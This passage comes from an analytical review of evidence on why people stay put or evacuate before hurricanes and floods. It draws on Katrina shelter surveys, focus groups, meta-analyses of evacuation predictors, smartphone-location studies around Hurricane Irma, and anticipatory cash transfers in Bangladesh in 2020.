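Interviewers also asked the stayers whether they could have found a way to leave, and 56% said yes while 42% said no. This question is more useful than the one about the main reason because it covers a single barrier. The 42% is close to the 46% who gave a lack of means as their main reason, but it is impossible to tell from the totals whether the same people gave both answers.

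Both figures depend on what people took "a way" to mean. After days without food or water, someone might count a long walk or a loan from a hostile brother-in-law as a way out, though neither would have seemed worth it on the Saturday before the storm. Pride and fear of blame could also have led evacuees to insist that they had been trapped, since federal officials had publicly described staying as a choice nine days before the interviews began. More than half still said they could have got out. Because that answer invited blame, it deserves some extra weight, and it makes it hard to argue that nearly everyone who stayed was stranded.

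What people heard from officials made a larger difference. Among those who heard an evacuation order with clear instructions, 55% left before the storm, compared with 26% of those who found the instructions unclear and 16% of those who heard no order. Zamore found that 42% of Black respondents with incomes above $10,000 left early, against 34% of those with less, a small gap that might be due to chance. Income probably mattered more in the city as a whole than among these respondents, because few well-off people ended up in a shelter.

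Zamore's figures also imply that only about a third of the people who stayed had disregarded an order they heard and understood. About 27% of respondents heard no order, and 83% of them stayed. About a third of those who did hear one thought it was unclear, and 75% of those who found it unclear stayed. Among the people who stayed, therefore, roughly 36% had heard no order, 29% had heard an unclear one and 35% had heard a clear one.

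The link between hearing the order and leaving may be weaker than it seems. People who already planned to leave probably followed the news more closely, and people who ignored an order may prefer to believe later that none was given. The figures still matter for interpreting the 28% who had expected a milder storm. If some of them never heard the order, a clear one might have changed their minds, but those who heard it and discounted it would have needed something more.

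### Who was not in the shelters

A survey of people in shelters leaves out those who died. *Relationality*, an article on social isolation and resilience, reports that two-thirds of those who died in Katrina were 65 or older, while only 18% of Zamore's respondents were 55 or older. Twelve percent of respondents said they couldn't leave or were caring for someone who couldn't, but the share among everyone who stayed was probably higher, because older people are more likely to be ill, disabled or alone.

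Better-off people are missing too. Those who left early and had money or relatives elsewhere went to hotels and spare rooms, and those who stayed in houses that remained dry had less need of a shelter. *Leaving New Orleans*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes riding out storms as an old local tradition. In earlier hurricanes, many wealthier residents had "evacuated vertically" to the upper floors of downtown hotels, though hotel officials refused them rooms as Katrina approached. These residents had the means to leave, so including more of them would raise the share who stayed because they doubted the danger.

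These omissions bias the survey in opposite directions, and nobody can say by how much. The survey is good evidence about the poor, mostly Black evacuees who survived and were taken in by Houston, but weaker evidence about the others who stayed. SSRC's *The Evacuation of Older People* estimates that about 70,000 people remained in the city, 25,000 of whom took refuge in the Superdome, while Zamore's paper puts the number at 100,000 to 150,000.

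### Interviews after Katrina

Longer interviews let people explain how one difficulty led to another. Eisenman and colleagues interviewed 58 evacuees in Houston's main evacuation centres from September 9 to 12, at almost the same time as the survey. Most were African American and had low incomes. Their ties to extended family, friends and community groups influenced the other factors in their decisions. This is hard to record in a survey that asks for one main reason, because relatives can affect every step between the warning and the action. For example, a cousin might call and convince a household that the storm is serious, but also need a seat in its only car.

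*African Americans' Decisions Not to Evacuate New Orleans Before Hurricane Katrina* (Elder, Xirasagar and colleagues, 2007) reports on six focus groups, held within two months of the storm, with 53 people from New Orleans who were evacuated to Columbia, South Carolina. Participants had been optimistic because they had ridden out earlier hurricanes at home and because of their religious faith. Inconsistent evacuation orders had made the hurricane seem less severe. Participants also talked about a lack of money, crime in their neighbourhoods, and racism.

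*African Americans Evacuated After Hurricane Katrina*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, describes the same six conversations as the article but with a different emphasis. It lists perceived racism in access to public transport out of the city, available cash and contradictory orders as common themes, and concludes that participants were socially vulnerable. Its findings do not mention past hurricanes or faith. Readers might conclude from the article that people had been too optimistic, but from the abstract that they had been too poor.

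Both accounts include contradictory orders, which show how officials can cause disbelief. A resident who hears one official recommend leaving and another order it may reasonably conclude that the danger is uncertain. The complaints about racism are harder to classify. If people were denied seats on a bus, they lacked the means to leave. But if they never looked for a bus because they assumed none would come for them, their distrust of the authorities was a barrier that a better forecast would not have removed.

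These focus groups cannot show how common each reason was. The participants were a convenience sample. Two-thirds were men, their average age was about 50, and 69% had no children at home. They also heard one another's answers, which may have made some reasons easier to mention than others.

Stephens and colleagues asked their 79 survivors to describe from the beginning what had happened before, during and after the hurricane, without suggesting any reasons to them, and then counted the themes that came up. Most leavers and most stayers said they had underestimated the storm, so underestimating it did not by itself keep people at home. The leavers all had vehicles, and people need less convincing to leave when they can drive themselves than when they would have to ask for a lift.

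The two groups differed more in how they talked about planning. Seventy-nine percent of leavers described assessing the risk, compared with 32% of stayers, and 84% of leavers described looking ahead, compared with 27% of stayers. One leaver had immediately started phoning hotels. The stayers may have ignored the danger until it was too late. It is equally possible that people with no car and no money for a hotel saw little point in working out when to leave.

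Stephens and colleagues also studied how outsiders explained the same behaviour. They asked 461 observers, 144 of them relief workers who had met survivors, for three words to describe people who left and three to describe people who stayed. Lack of resources was the most common theme in the descriptions of stayers, appearing in 52% of them, but 27% mentioned stubbornness or other inflexibility, and 15% mentioned stupidity or something similar. Being smart was mentioned in 28% of the descriptions of leavers and in none of those of stayers.

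The observers then read about two survivors, each described as friendly, responsible and hardworking, with a spouse and two children. One went to stay with a friend in another state. The other had no close friends or family outside the threatened area and stayed. The observers rated how much sense each survivor's behaviour made on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were 3.87 for leaving and 2.65 for staying. The researchers attribute the difference to a middle-class American assumption that sensible people take control of their circumstances. Hindsight may also explain it, since the observers knew that the levees in New Orleans had broken. In either case, they judged the survivor who stayed more harshly despite knowing what had made leaving difficult. The relief workers, who had seen such obstacles first-hand, were somewhat less harsh.

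### What people say they would do

Surveys taken before a storm avoid hindsight, but they measure intentions. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of hurricane preparedness finds one-third on high risk coast will refuse* describes interviews that the Harvard School of Public Health conducted in June and July 2007 with 5,046 adults in eight southern states, all living in counties within 20 miles of the coast. Thirty-one percent said they would not leave for a major hurricane even if the government told them to, up from 23% a year earlier. Robert Blendon, the project's director, was concerned that people were becoming less willing to leave as more time passed since the hurricanes of 2005. Two surveys cannot establish a trend, but the increase fits the finding that demand for insurance rises just after a disaster.

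People could give several reasons for staying, and on average they gave more than two. Seventy-five percent said their home was well built and they would be safe there, 56% thought the roads would be too crowded, and 36% thought evacuating would be dangerous. A third worried about theft or damage to their possessions, and 27% did not want to leave their pets. At least 31% gave both the safety of their home and crowded roads as reasons. The concerns about roads are doubts about response efficacy, or whether evacuating would work. A more alarming forecast would not address these doubts and might strengthen them, because it would put more cars on the road.

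Having no car was the most common main reason in the Houston shelters, but it is not among these top reasons. One explanation is that people without the means to leave often say they would go. The Harvard figures for different racial groups are consistent with this.

| Residents of high-risk coastal counties, 2007 | Would leave if told to | Need help to leave and have not arranged it |
|---|---|---|
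| African American | 73% | 17% |
| Latino | 71% | 10% |
| White | 59% | 3% |

The groups most willing to leave were also the least able to. Among people who intended to leave, 18% of those earning less than $25,000 a year lacked the help they would need, compared with 4% of those earning more. A survey that asks only people who refuse to leave for their reasons will therefore mostly record beliefs and preferences, because it leaves out people who say they would go but are too poor to do so.

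After Katrina, only 14% of New Orleans residents said they would stay, compared with 32% of people elsewhere. But 61% did not know where to find an evacuation shelter, compared with 38% elsewhere, and 54% were confident that someone would rescue them if necessary.

A later survey by the American Automobile Association found a similar level of refusal. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Around a quarter of Florida homeowners favor staying put during hurricanes* (2023), about a quarter of Floridians said they ignored evacuation warnings, and more than half said they would leave only for a storm of Category 3 or higher on the five-point scale. Their leading reasons for staying included having no option for pets, expecting the storm to miss, having nowhere to go and fearing looters, again a mixture of disbelief and lack of means. That scale measures only wind, so someone who waits for a Category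 3 storm could drown in the flood from a weaker one.

### Surveys as a hurricane approached

Researchers can reduce both problems by phoning people while a storm is on its way. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018) combines surveys taken as Hurricanes Earl (2010), Irene (2011), Isaac (2012) and Sandy (2012) approached the United States. Interviewers reached 2,331 coastal residents two or three days before each storm was due. They asked residents how likely they thought damage was, what they had done so far and whether they planned to leave.

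Residents threatened by Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy took the forecasts seriously, according to surveys by Meyer, Baker and colleagues reported in *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (2014). On average, they thought hurricane-force winds were about five times as likely to reach them as scientists did. But only 13% of those in Isaac's path and 17% of those in Sandy's expected any personal harm. They underestimated the damage such winds could do and mistakenly thought wind was a greater threat than water. They had prepared well for a short, modest windstorm but not for a serious flood.

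These people believed that a hurricane was coming but not what it would do to them, so asking whether they believed the warning would not have revealed the problem. In the Isaac survey, even among people living within 500 feet of water, 40% thought their main danger was wind. The 28% in the Houston shelters who had thought Katrina would be less bad may also have been thinking of wind rather than flooding.

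Only 19% of the people in Hurricane Sandy's path, and 38% of those who said they lived in an evacuation zone, planned to leave. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy*, which describes a survey by New York City's health department about six weeks after the storm, also reports that few residents there obeyed mandatory orders. Before officials issued any orders, almost 60% of the people surveyed in threatened areas said they would go, but fewer than 40% did after the orders came. Milch and colleagues think that leaving seems easy while it is hypothetical, and that people notice the drawbacks once they have to pack.

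Another possible explanation is that the people who meant to leave had already gone, so interviewers reached only those who remained. Meyer and colleagues found that the number of people at home to answer the phone did not fall noticeably after the orders, which counts against this. But the interviewers completed only about 60 calls in each period of the day, and at most one call in ten led to an interview, so they could easily have missed a modest exodus. Even so, the drop in willingness is a reason to treat the Harvard figures as optimistic. If willingness falls by a third when an order arrives, many of the 73% of African Americans and 59% of white residents who said they would go would also have stayed.

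Householders' other preparations were limited too. Of 164 people who said that Sandy had already reached them or would within six hours, three had put up window protection and another 18 had permanent protection. Many of the rest probably had no shutters. Even among people whose homes a hurricane had damaged before, only 13% owned window protection. A household without shutters lacks the means to protect its windows two days before landfall, but that may be because it didn't think shutters were worth buying the previous spring.

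When interviewers asked people why they had not put up their shutters, the most common answer was that it was too soon, given by 56% during Irene and 53% during Isaac. Most respondents during Irene thought they had at least seven hours before the storm would affect their homes, though dangerous winds can arrive long before the centre of a hurricane. Thinking it is too soon is different from doubting the warning or lacking the means to act. Surveys taken after the event probably miss this reason, because a person who kept postponing the job until the wind was too strong might later say that there had been no time, or that the storm had not seemed so bad.

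People's memories of what they feared can also change after a storm. Milch and colleagues note that some studies of hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Ike found that people had based their decisions on the threat of flooding as well as wind. Those researchers questioned residents four or five months after the storms, when they had seen many pictures of flooded streets and broken levees. People questioned before landfall mostly talked about wind. The studies covered different storms, so memory may not explain the whole difference, but it is a good reason to be cautious about what people say they feared when they are asked after a flood.

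People may also be unaware of some of their reasons. Only 1% of those who planned to stay during Sandy gave friends or relatives as their main reason, which seems to contradict both the smoke experiment and the interviews by Eisenman and colleagues. Milch and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing others prepare was the best predictor of whether a household prepared. They suggest that residents may drive past unshuttered houses without noticing the effect on their own plans, or may not like to admit that they copied the neighbours. Friends and relatives may also matter less for hurricanes, because television covers them so thoroughly that people have little need to ask around. All three explanations would produce the same 1%, so we cannot tell from the surveys which is right.

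The Sandy results differ from those in the Houston shelters partly because the surveys reached different kinds of people. In the Sandy survey, 89% owned their homes and 83% were white. Only 5% reported an income below $25,000, though half did not give one. In Zamore's sample, 38% had incomes below $10,000. Most coastal homeowners can afford to act, so a survey of them will mostly find people who misjudged the danger, while a survey of shelters will find many who had no way to leave. Neither survey shows how common each reason is across a whole city.

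### Surveys since the storms of 2024

After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck Florida within two weeks of each other in 2024, several groups surveyed residents. Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026) collected 1,324 responses to an online questionnaire about preparedness, risk perception and evacuation in Pinellas County, on the Gulf coast. Jennifer Collins, a geoscientist at the University of South Florida, led the project. The local radio station WUSF reported on Collins's research in *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (2025), saying that people were more likely to leave when forecasts were clear, specific to their area and explicit about the expected impact. This agrees with the Houston figures on clear and unclear orders, and with the Sandy evidence that people can accept a forecast and still not see what it means for their own street.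 But an online survey is likely to miss people with poor internet access, who may be the ones clear forecasts don't reach.

Florida International University polled 803 adults in 32 Florida counties after the same season. Its *2025 Annual Hurricane Preparedness and Mitigation Poll Report* (2025) reports high awareness but uneven preparedness. Awareness of hurricanes in general is weak evidence of belief, since the people in Sandy's path were also well aware of the storm.

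*Disaster preparedness and response among individuals or their immediate family members lacking legal status* (2025) provides better evidence on how reasons combine. Its national survey asked about each reason for disobeying an evacuation order separately, so people could give more than one. The table shows city residents' answers.

| Reason for disobeying an evacuation order | Respondent or close relative lacks legal status | Other respondents |
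|---|---|---|
| Had been all right after ignoring an earlier order | 77% | 37% |
| Not enough money | 79% | 47% |
| No safe place to go | 69% | 45% |
| Not enough transport | 67% | 37% |
| Could not miss work | 71% | 29% |

Among city residents in families without legal status, at least 56% must have given both a lack of money and past good luck as reasons for staying. A question that asked only for the main reason would have hidden this overlap. The exact figures are less trustworthy than the general pattern, because the group was small (about 80 people) and some may have agreed with any reason they were offered. Between 62% and 79% said yes to each of eight quite different reasons, including a need for regular medical care. The other city residents, who said yes less readily, also mentioned money more often than past luck.

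*Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports a survey of 362 residents of coastal Bangladesh. In the survey, 94% expressed confidence in cyclone alerts, compared with 54% who had trusted them during the cyclone of 1991. Yet 37% had not evacuated during the most recent severe cyclone. Even if all of the 6% who lacked confidence were among those who stayed, at least 31% of residents trusted the alerts and stayed anyway. About half of those who stayed, or 18% of all participants, lived in sturdy houses and chose to remain in them. They had a good reason to, since a stronger house already reduced the harm that leaving was meant to prevent.

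## How those who left differ from those who stayed

Researchers can also compare people who left with people who stayed, which does not require either group to know its own reasons. In the Harvard survey, crowded roads were among the most common reasons people gave for refusing to leave. But when Huang combined four studies of real hurricanes, people who worried about traffic jams were no less likely to leave than people who did not. Presumably many of those who left also expected crowded roads.

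Surveys of people's reasons can rarely be used to compare the two groups, because researchers usually ask stayers only why they stayed and leavers only why they left. Huang excluded such answers from the pooled results, and also cited the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people have poor insight into the causes of their own behaviour.

Comparing people who left with people who stayed does not show for certain why they left. People who live on the beach are more likely than people inland to receive an evacuation order, but they are also in more danger from the sea. If they leave more often, the order may not be the only reason.

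### How to read the numbers

Studies often report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. By a common convention, .1 is a small correlation, .3 is medium and .5 is large. Suppose half of a town's residents hear an evacuation order and half of the residents leave. The correlation then equals the difference in the rate of leaving between those who heard the order and those who did not. If r is .36, 68% of those who heard it left, compared with 32% of those who did not. If r is .10, the rates are 55% and 45%.

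A meta-analysis pools the correlations from many studies, giving more weight to larger ones:

pooled r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …),

where n is the number of people in each study. A study of 900 people that found a correlation of .30 and a study of 100 people that found .10 would give a pooled correlation of .28.

Other studies use regression, which estimates how one factor is related to leaving among people who are alike in other measured ways, such as their distance from the coast. This removes some misleading differences, but it can hide a real effect. If money helps people leave mainly by paying for a car, it will seem to make little difference in a regression that compares only people with the same number of cars.

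### Warnings, neighbours and expected harm

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is the largest comparison of this kind, pooling 38 studies of real hurricane warnings and 11 of hypothetical ones. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw signs of the storm or other people leaving, or expected severe harm to themselves. Demographics had weaker and less consistent effects. The figures below come from an earlier version of the analysis, in Huang's dissertation, which covered 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones.

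| Factor | Studies of real hurricanes pooled | Correlation with leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning or order | 16 | .36 |
| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 8 | .32 |
| Expecting death or injury | 6 | .22 |
| Expecting damage from storm surge | 5 | .22 |
| Seeing businesses close | 2 | .20 |
| Living in a high-risk area | 18 | .17 |
| Expecting wind damage | 8 | .14 |
| Expecting flood damage | 11 | .13 |
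| Owning one's home | 24 | −.10 |
| Being female | 21 | .08 |
| Having children at home | 23 | .07 |
| Education | 17 | .02 |
| Income | 27 | .01 |
| Age | 22 | −.01 |

Official warnings are the strongest predictor of who leaves, but this does not show that believing in the danger matters more than having the means to leave. People who are told to evacuate learn about the danger, but they may also get open shelters, buses and a day off work. Part of the correlation probably exists because officials order people out of the most dangerous places, and because people who left are more likely to remember being told to. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the pooled figure was .25 instead of .36 in the seven studies that reported simple correlations.

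In all eight studies that covered other people's departures, people who saw others leave were more likely to leave themselves. This supports the suggestion that people in Hurricane Sandy's path copied their neighbours without realising it. But neighbours also face the same flood and hear the same orders, so they would tend to leave at the same time even if they didn't copy each other.

The correlations between expecting harm and leaving, from .13 to .22, are smaller than might be expected if disbelief were the main reason people stayed. The true correlations may be even smaller, because most researchers asked about expectations after the storm, when people who had left may have remembered more fear than they had felt.

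People imagining a hurricane respond to different things from people facing one. In hypothetical studies, the correlation between official warnings and leaving was only .15, less than half the figure for real storms. The correlation between the hurricane's intensity and leaving was .31, compared with .07 in real storms. People seem to overestimate how much a storm's intensity would influence them and underestimate how much an official warning would. Some of the difference may come from the research design, since people surveyed about one real hurricane all faced much the same storm.

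Huang also found five studies of people who had previously evacuated for a storm that then missed them. In four of the five, people with this experience were less likely to leave the next time, but the pooled correlation was only −.06 and could easily be zero. That is consistent with the small cry-wolf effect in the British experiment on forecasts.

Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, reviewed 83 papers on hurricanes, floods, tsunamis, wildfires and volcanoes. They also found that people who thought they were at risk were more likely to leave, and that mandatory orders were more effective than voluntary ones. The two reviews draw on many of the same studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

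Thompson and colleagues list being female, younger or white as the characteristics most commonly associated with leaving, but Huang's pooled correlations for age and for being white are almost exactly zero. The results differ largely because the methods do. Of the 22 studies of age that Huang collected, five found that older people were significantly less likely to leave and 17 found no significant link. Listing only the significant findings makes age seem important, but averaging all the results suggests that it hardly matters.

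A single average can also be misleading when the true effect differs from place to place. Huang estimated that in 80% of settings the correlation between official warnings and leaving would fall between .16 and .57, a range from weak to strong. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018, accounted for this with random-effects models, which assume that the true effect varies between studies.

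Pooling the studies cannot correct for weaknesses that most of them share. Only two of the 83 papers that Thompson and colleagues reviewed reported studies that began before the disaster and followed the same people through it. One of these found that people who left before Hurricane Ivan in 2004 were nearly six times as likely as those who stayed to leave before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. This consistency fits either explanation of inaction, because people's access to a reliable car and their trust in forecasts probably both changed little in a year.

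### Believing that leaving would help

Response efficacy is not among the 34 factors in Huang's analysis, so the best evidence on it comes from surveys of intentions. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, Morss and colleagues described a hypothetical hurricane online to coastal residents of the United States and asked whether they would leave. The two best predictors were how much people thought evacuating would reduce the harm to them and how likely they thought they were to get hurt if they stayed. These predicted intentions much better than worry, fear, or beliefs about the storm's wind, surge and rain.

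This helps explain why, in surveys taken before Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy, residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds but few expected to be harmed. Warning such people of stronger winds may help less than explaining how people drown in houses like theirs and where they would be safe.

Yet the result is biased towards beliefs, because nobody answering an online survey has to find a car or pay for a room, so a lack of means has little chance to affect the answers. People who have already decided not to leave may also say that leaving is useless, in which case their low response efficacy results from the decision. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, a survey of the Miami and Houston areas, found that people who had an evacuation plan were more likely to say they would leave. A plan usually includes a destination and a way of getting there, so intentions are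 difficult to separate from means even in surveys that try.

Researchers also know little about how well intentions predict behaviour. Thompson and colleagues found only one study that had checked, by questioning people before and after Hurricane Lili. Sixty-eight percent had done what they expected to do, but the study included only 51 people. The same review found only one study of self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out an action. Self-efficacy was among the best predictors of intentions to leave in a flood, but that study covered just 40 people in Mumbai.

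People who expect evacuation to save lives are probably right on average. *Should We Flee?* (Kaplan, 2026) compared American counties under evacuation orders with similarly affected counties without them, and found that the orders reduced deaths. The counties with orders also had lower incomes, fewer jobs and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm. Response efficacy therefore depends on what a person is trying to protect, since leaving makes a shopkeeper safer but may not help the business.

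### Why income predicts so little

Across 27 studies of real hurricanes, covering nearly 27,000 people, income was almost unrelated to leaving. The pooled correlation was .01, with a margin of error from −.05 to .07, so even the highest plausible figure is small. Thompson and colleagues also found no clear pattern. Richer people were more likely to leave in five studies and less likely in five others, and there was no link in four. One would expect richer people to leave more often if lack of means kept many people at home.

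One possible explanation is that poorer people have more reason to leave but less ability to do so. They are more likely to live in mobile homes, which a hurricane can destroy, and less likely to own a house they want to protect. The following invented example has 100 poorer and 100 richer households. In both groups, 80% of those in fragile homes and 40% of those in sturdy homes want to leave, but a quarter of the poorer households that want to leave cannot.

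| | Poorer households | Richer households |
|---|---|---|
| Live in fragile homes | 60 | 20 |
| Live in sturdy homes | 40 | 80 |
| Want to leave | 64 | 48 |
| Want to leave but cannot | 16 | 0 |
| Leave | 48 | 48 |

In this example, poorer and richer households leave at the same rate, even though 16 poorer households are trapped. A researcher could detect this by comparing households in the same kind of home. Among households in fragile homes, 60% of the poorer and 80% of the richer would leave.

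Real studies do not clearly show this pattern. If differences in housing were hiding a large effect of income, regressions that control for other factors should tend to find it. In Huang's analysis, six studies that reported simple correlations gave a pooled figure of −.01, and adding the results of regressions raised it only to .01. This makes a large hidden effect less likely, but it is not decisive, because some of those regressions may have left out the type of home or controlled for things that money buys.

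A better explanation for the weak correlation is that income is a poor measure of whether a household can leave. The 34 factors that Huang reviewed did not include owning a car, having savings or having somewhere to stay, yet in the Katrina interviews by Stephens and colleagues, people who left were much more likely to own a vehicle than people who stayed. A low-paid worker with a full tank and a sister two hours inland may find it easier to leave than a better-paid neighbour who has neither. *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes Florida surveys in which the main obstacle to evacuating in the 2019 hurricane season was the cost of a hotel, which people who can stay with relatives do not have to pay.

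Thompson and colleagues report that households with a disabled member were less likely to leave, as were households with pets, especially those that had no pet carriers or kept several animals outdoors.

The few studies in Huang's analysis that measured concerns about costs more directly are hard to interpret. Three covered expected disruption to people's jobs. In one, people who expected disruption were less likely to leave, and the other two found no clear link. The pooled correlation was −.07. Two studies covered the expense of evacuating, and people who were concerned about it were, if anything, slightly more likely to leave (.08, which could be due to chance). This may be because people who are seriously planning to leave are more likely to think about the expense. Concern about the expense also doesn't show whether people could afford it.

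Surveys may miss the people for whom money matters most. *Leveraging Twitter to gauge evacuation compliance* warns that web surveys can leave out people who are old, poor or less educated, and cites an Australian comparison in which 27% of people responded by phone, 7% by post and 2% online. More than 60% of the studies that Thompson and colleagues reviewed had a response rate below half or did not report one. The one study that followed up with non-respondents found that they differed from respondents in demographics and in their answers to important questions.

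The weak correlation is evidence against the simple view that the rich leave and the poor stay. But it is little help in estimating how many households had no means of leaving, because most of the studies did not measure that. A much more direct test would be to give some households money and see whether more of them leave.

### The partisan gap before Hurricane Irma

Phone-location records let researchers track the movements of millions of people without surveying them. An app reports the phone's location, and researchers treat the place where the phone usually is at night as the owner's home. They count the owner as having evacuated if the phone is somewhere else for long enough around the time of a storm.

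The clearest evidence from phone data that disbelief affects behaviour comes from Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida on September 10, 2017. On September 5, the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that official hurricane warnings were a way of spreading panic to promote a climate change agenda. Mainstream news outlets repeated his remarks to a wider audience. Two days later, he hinted on air that he would leave too.

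Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political storms*, estimated that 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated before Hurricane Irma, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. They used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas and precinct results from the 2016 presidential election. The gap was about the same when they compared people living within 150 metres of each other, who would have faced nearly the same wind and water.

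A difference in resources could not easily explain this gap. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*, the researchers used census data to control for demographic differences. The timing is even stronger evidence, because the two groups had left at about the same rate in the two days before Limbaugh's broadcast. The gap was widest on September 6 and 7, when Google searches for his name and "hurricane" peaked, and there was no such gap in earlier hurricanes. Resources such as cars and savings do not change that quickly, so a change in what Republicans believed, or in whom they trusted, is a much more likely explanation.

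However, Long and colleagues could not see how individuals had voted or who had heard the broadcast. They inferred people's politics from their precincts, and in a precinct that voted 59% for Trump, a phone that stayed at home might have belonged to a Clinton voter who saw that the neighbours were staying. Probably few people leave a week before a hurricane, so an earlier gap might have been too small to detect. The researchers also did not directly account for local evacuation orders, although people living 150 metres apart would usually have been under the same one. These problems make it uncertain how much of the gap Limbaugh himself caused, but they do not suggest another cause that would have appeared in the same week.

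The gap also gives a rough idea of how much inaction this kind of disbelief caused. Of every 100 likely Trump voters, 66 stayed. If they had left at the same rate as likely Clinton voters, 55 would have stayed, so the partisan gap accounts for about 11 of the 66, or one in six. The other 55 may have disbelieved the warning for reasons unrelated to politics, lacked the means to leave, or had good reason to stay. Many probably had good reason, since about 73% of Floridians were under a hurricane watch or warning and officials told far fewer to leave.

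### Orders, money and what phones cannot show

Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, used phone data from eight southeastern states between 2018 and 2023 to estimate how much people would pay to get away from a hurricane. They measured how much less often people make a trip when it costs more in fuel, wear on the car and time, and how much travel out of an area increased when a hurricane struck it. In their model, each extra dollar of travel cost reduces the appeal of a trip by 0.0062 units, and a hurricane at home increases it by 0.0424 units. The ratio of the two gives a willingness to pay of about $7 per person.

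This figure is an average over everyone in the affected areas, including those who stayed, and it leaves out lodging, so it is not the value a typical evacuee places on escaping. Comparing types of order is more informative. Willingness to pay was about $11 under a mandatory order, $5 under a voluntary order and $6 with no order, and only the first was clearly above zero. Weather alerts had no detectable effect on evacuation, although fewer people moved around in the places that received them. Some people may therefore have believed the alerts enough to cancel local trips without thinking they needed to leave town.

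People may ignore a voluntary order even if they believe the warning, because an order that leaves the decision to them gives them less help with an employer who expects them at work. Officials reserve mandatory orders for greater danger, so some of the extra travel under them may be a response to the storm itself. The estimated difference between mandatory orders and no order is also imprecise, and would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

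Unlike the surveys, the phone data show a clear link between income and evacuation. People in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods responded more strongly to mandatory orders, and the response grew steadily from the poorest quarter to the richest. Gellman and colleagues note that two earlier phone studies, by Yabe and Ukkusuri (2020) and by Younes, Darzi and Zhang (2021), found similar patterns. Wealthier people may also find it easier to stay away. Kaplan suggests that the lasting economic losses in evacuated counties probably came from delayed returns in wealthier neighbourhoods.

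Phone data may reveal this link because they include many people who would never answer a survey. Gellman and colleagues also compared each neighbourhood's travel with its own usual pattern, so that richer people's ordinary trips would not be mistaken for evacuations. But their income figures are for neighbourhoods, not households, and richer neighbourhoods are also better educated. Their residents may leave because they can afford to, because they understand the forecast better, or because they are more inclined to trust the officials who issue it. The income gap is therefore some evidence that having money helps people leave, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

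The number of people who left depends on how researchers define leaving. In the Irma study, a person had to spend more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home to count as having left. *Specifying evacuation return and home-switch stability during short-term disaster recovery*, a study of Hurricane Harvey in Texas, required a whole day outside the home neighbourhood. It also compared the result with the rate in normal weeks, because some people are always away. Both definitions would count a nurse sent to work in another city as an evacuee, but not a family that sheltered in the sturdier house next door.

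Phone location data leave out people without smartphones, who are probably older and poorer than average. For everyone else, the data show where the phone went but not why. *Location intelligence reveals the extent, timing, and spatial variation of hurricane preparedness* used phone data to map the parts of Harris County, Texas, where relatively few people prepared for Hurricane Harvey or left before it. An emergency manager could use such a map to decide which neighbourhoods need help, but not whether they need buses or a more convincing forecast.

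## Field trials that gave people money or information before a flood

The most direct way to test whether a barrier keeps people from leaving is to remove it and see whether more of them go. An emergency manager can use this test to find out whether a neighbourhood needs buses or a better forecast. If households stay because they lack money, more of them should leave when they are given money before a flood. If they stay because no warning reached them, a warning should have the same effect. A trial that gives people money changes what they can afford, whereas researchers who use phone data infer the value of leaving from the trips people make.

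Some people would have left anyway, so a trial needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random. Suppose researchers randomly pick 50 of 100 villages and give cash to every household in them. If 40% of those households leave, compared with 30% in the other villages, the cash caused about 10 in every 100 households to leave. Savings, trust in forecasts and distance from the river should be about the same in both groups on average, so they cannot explain the difference.

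Lack of money may have kept people from leaving even if giving them cash had only a small effect. The sum may have been too small or come too late, and households that also doubt the warning may stay however much they receive, like the 25 with both barriers in the example of 100 households. A clear effect is more informative, especially if the cash has no conditions. People can keep unconditional cash whether they leave or stay, so it does not reward them for leaving and mainly helps those who already wanted to go but could not afford to.

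### Cash before the Bangladesh floods of 2020

Most of the evidence comes from anticipatory cash transfers, which aid organisations pay to households after forecasters predict a disaster but before it strikes. Two organisations made these payments along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, during one of the country's highest and longest floods in decades. Each sent households 4,500 taka (about $53), enough to feed a family for roughly two weeks.

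The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society gave cash to 3,789 households between July 1 and 4, two weeks before the river reached its highest level on July 18, according to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods*. In *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households*, Gros, Pronti and colleagues compared 222 of these households with 222 similar ones that the Red Crescent had lacked the funds to pay. They matched households by propensity score, which is a household's estimated chance of receiving the cash given characteristics such as its size, its income and how badly its home flooded. After receiving a warning, 27% of recipients evacuated adults, compared with 11% of the others.

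About 87% of the people surveyed had received a warning, with no significant difference between the two groups, so warnings do not explain why recipients acted differently. Gros and colleagues suggest that the money helped families move elderly or sick relatives. Families give priority to children with or without cash, which would explain why the money made no significant difference to whether children were evacuated. Recipients also lost fewer animals, perhaps because they could hire boats or build floats. Nine percent of their cows and calves died, compared with 22% in the other group.

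The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, paid 23,434 households an average of seven days before the water peaked in their villages. To save time, it used only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received nothing. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) uses these households as the comparison group. The researchers surveyed 2,235 of these households and 6,803 that the programme had selected for payment, by phone, 10 to 12 weeks after the transfers.

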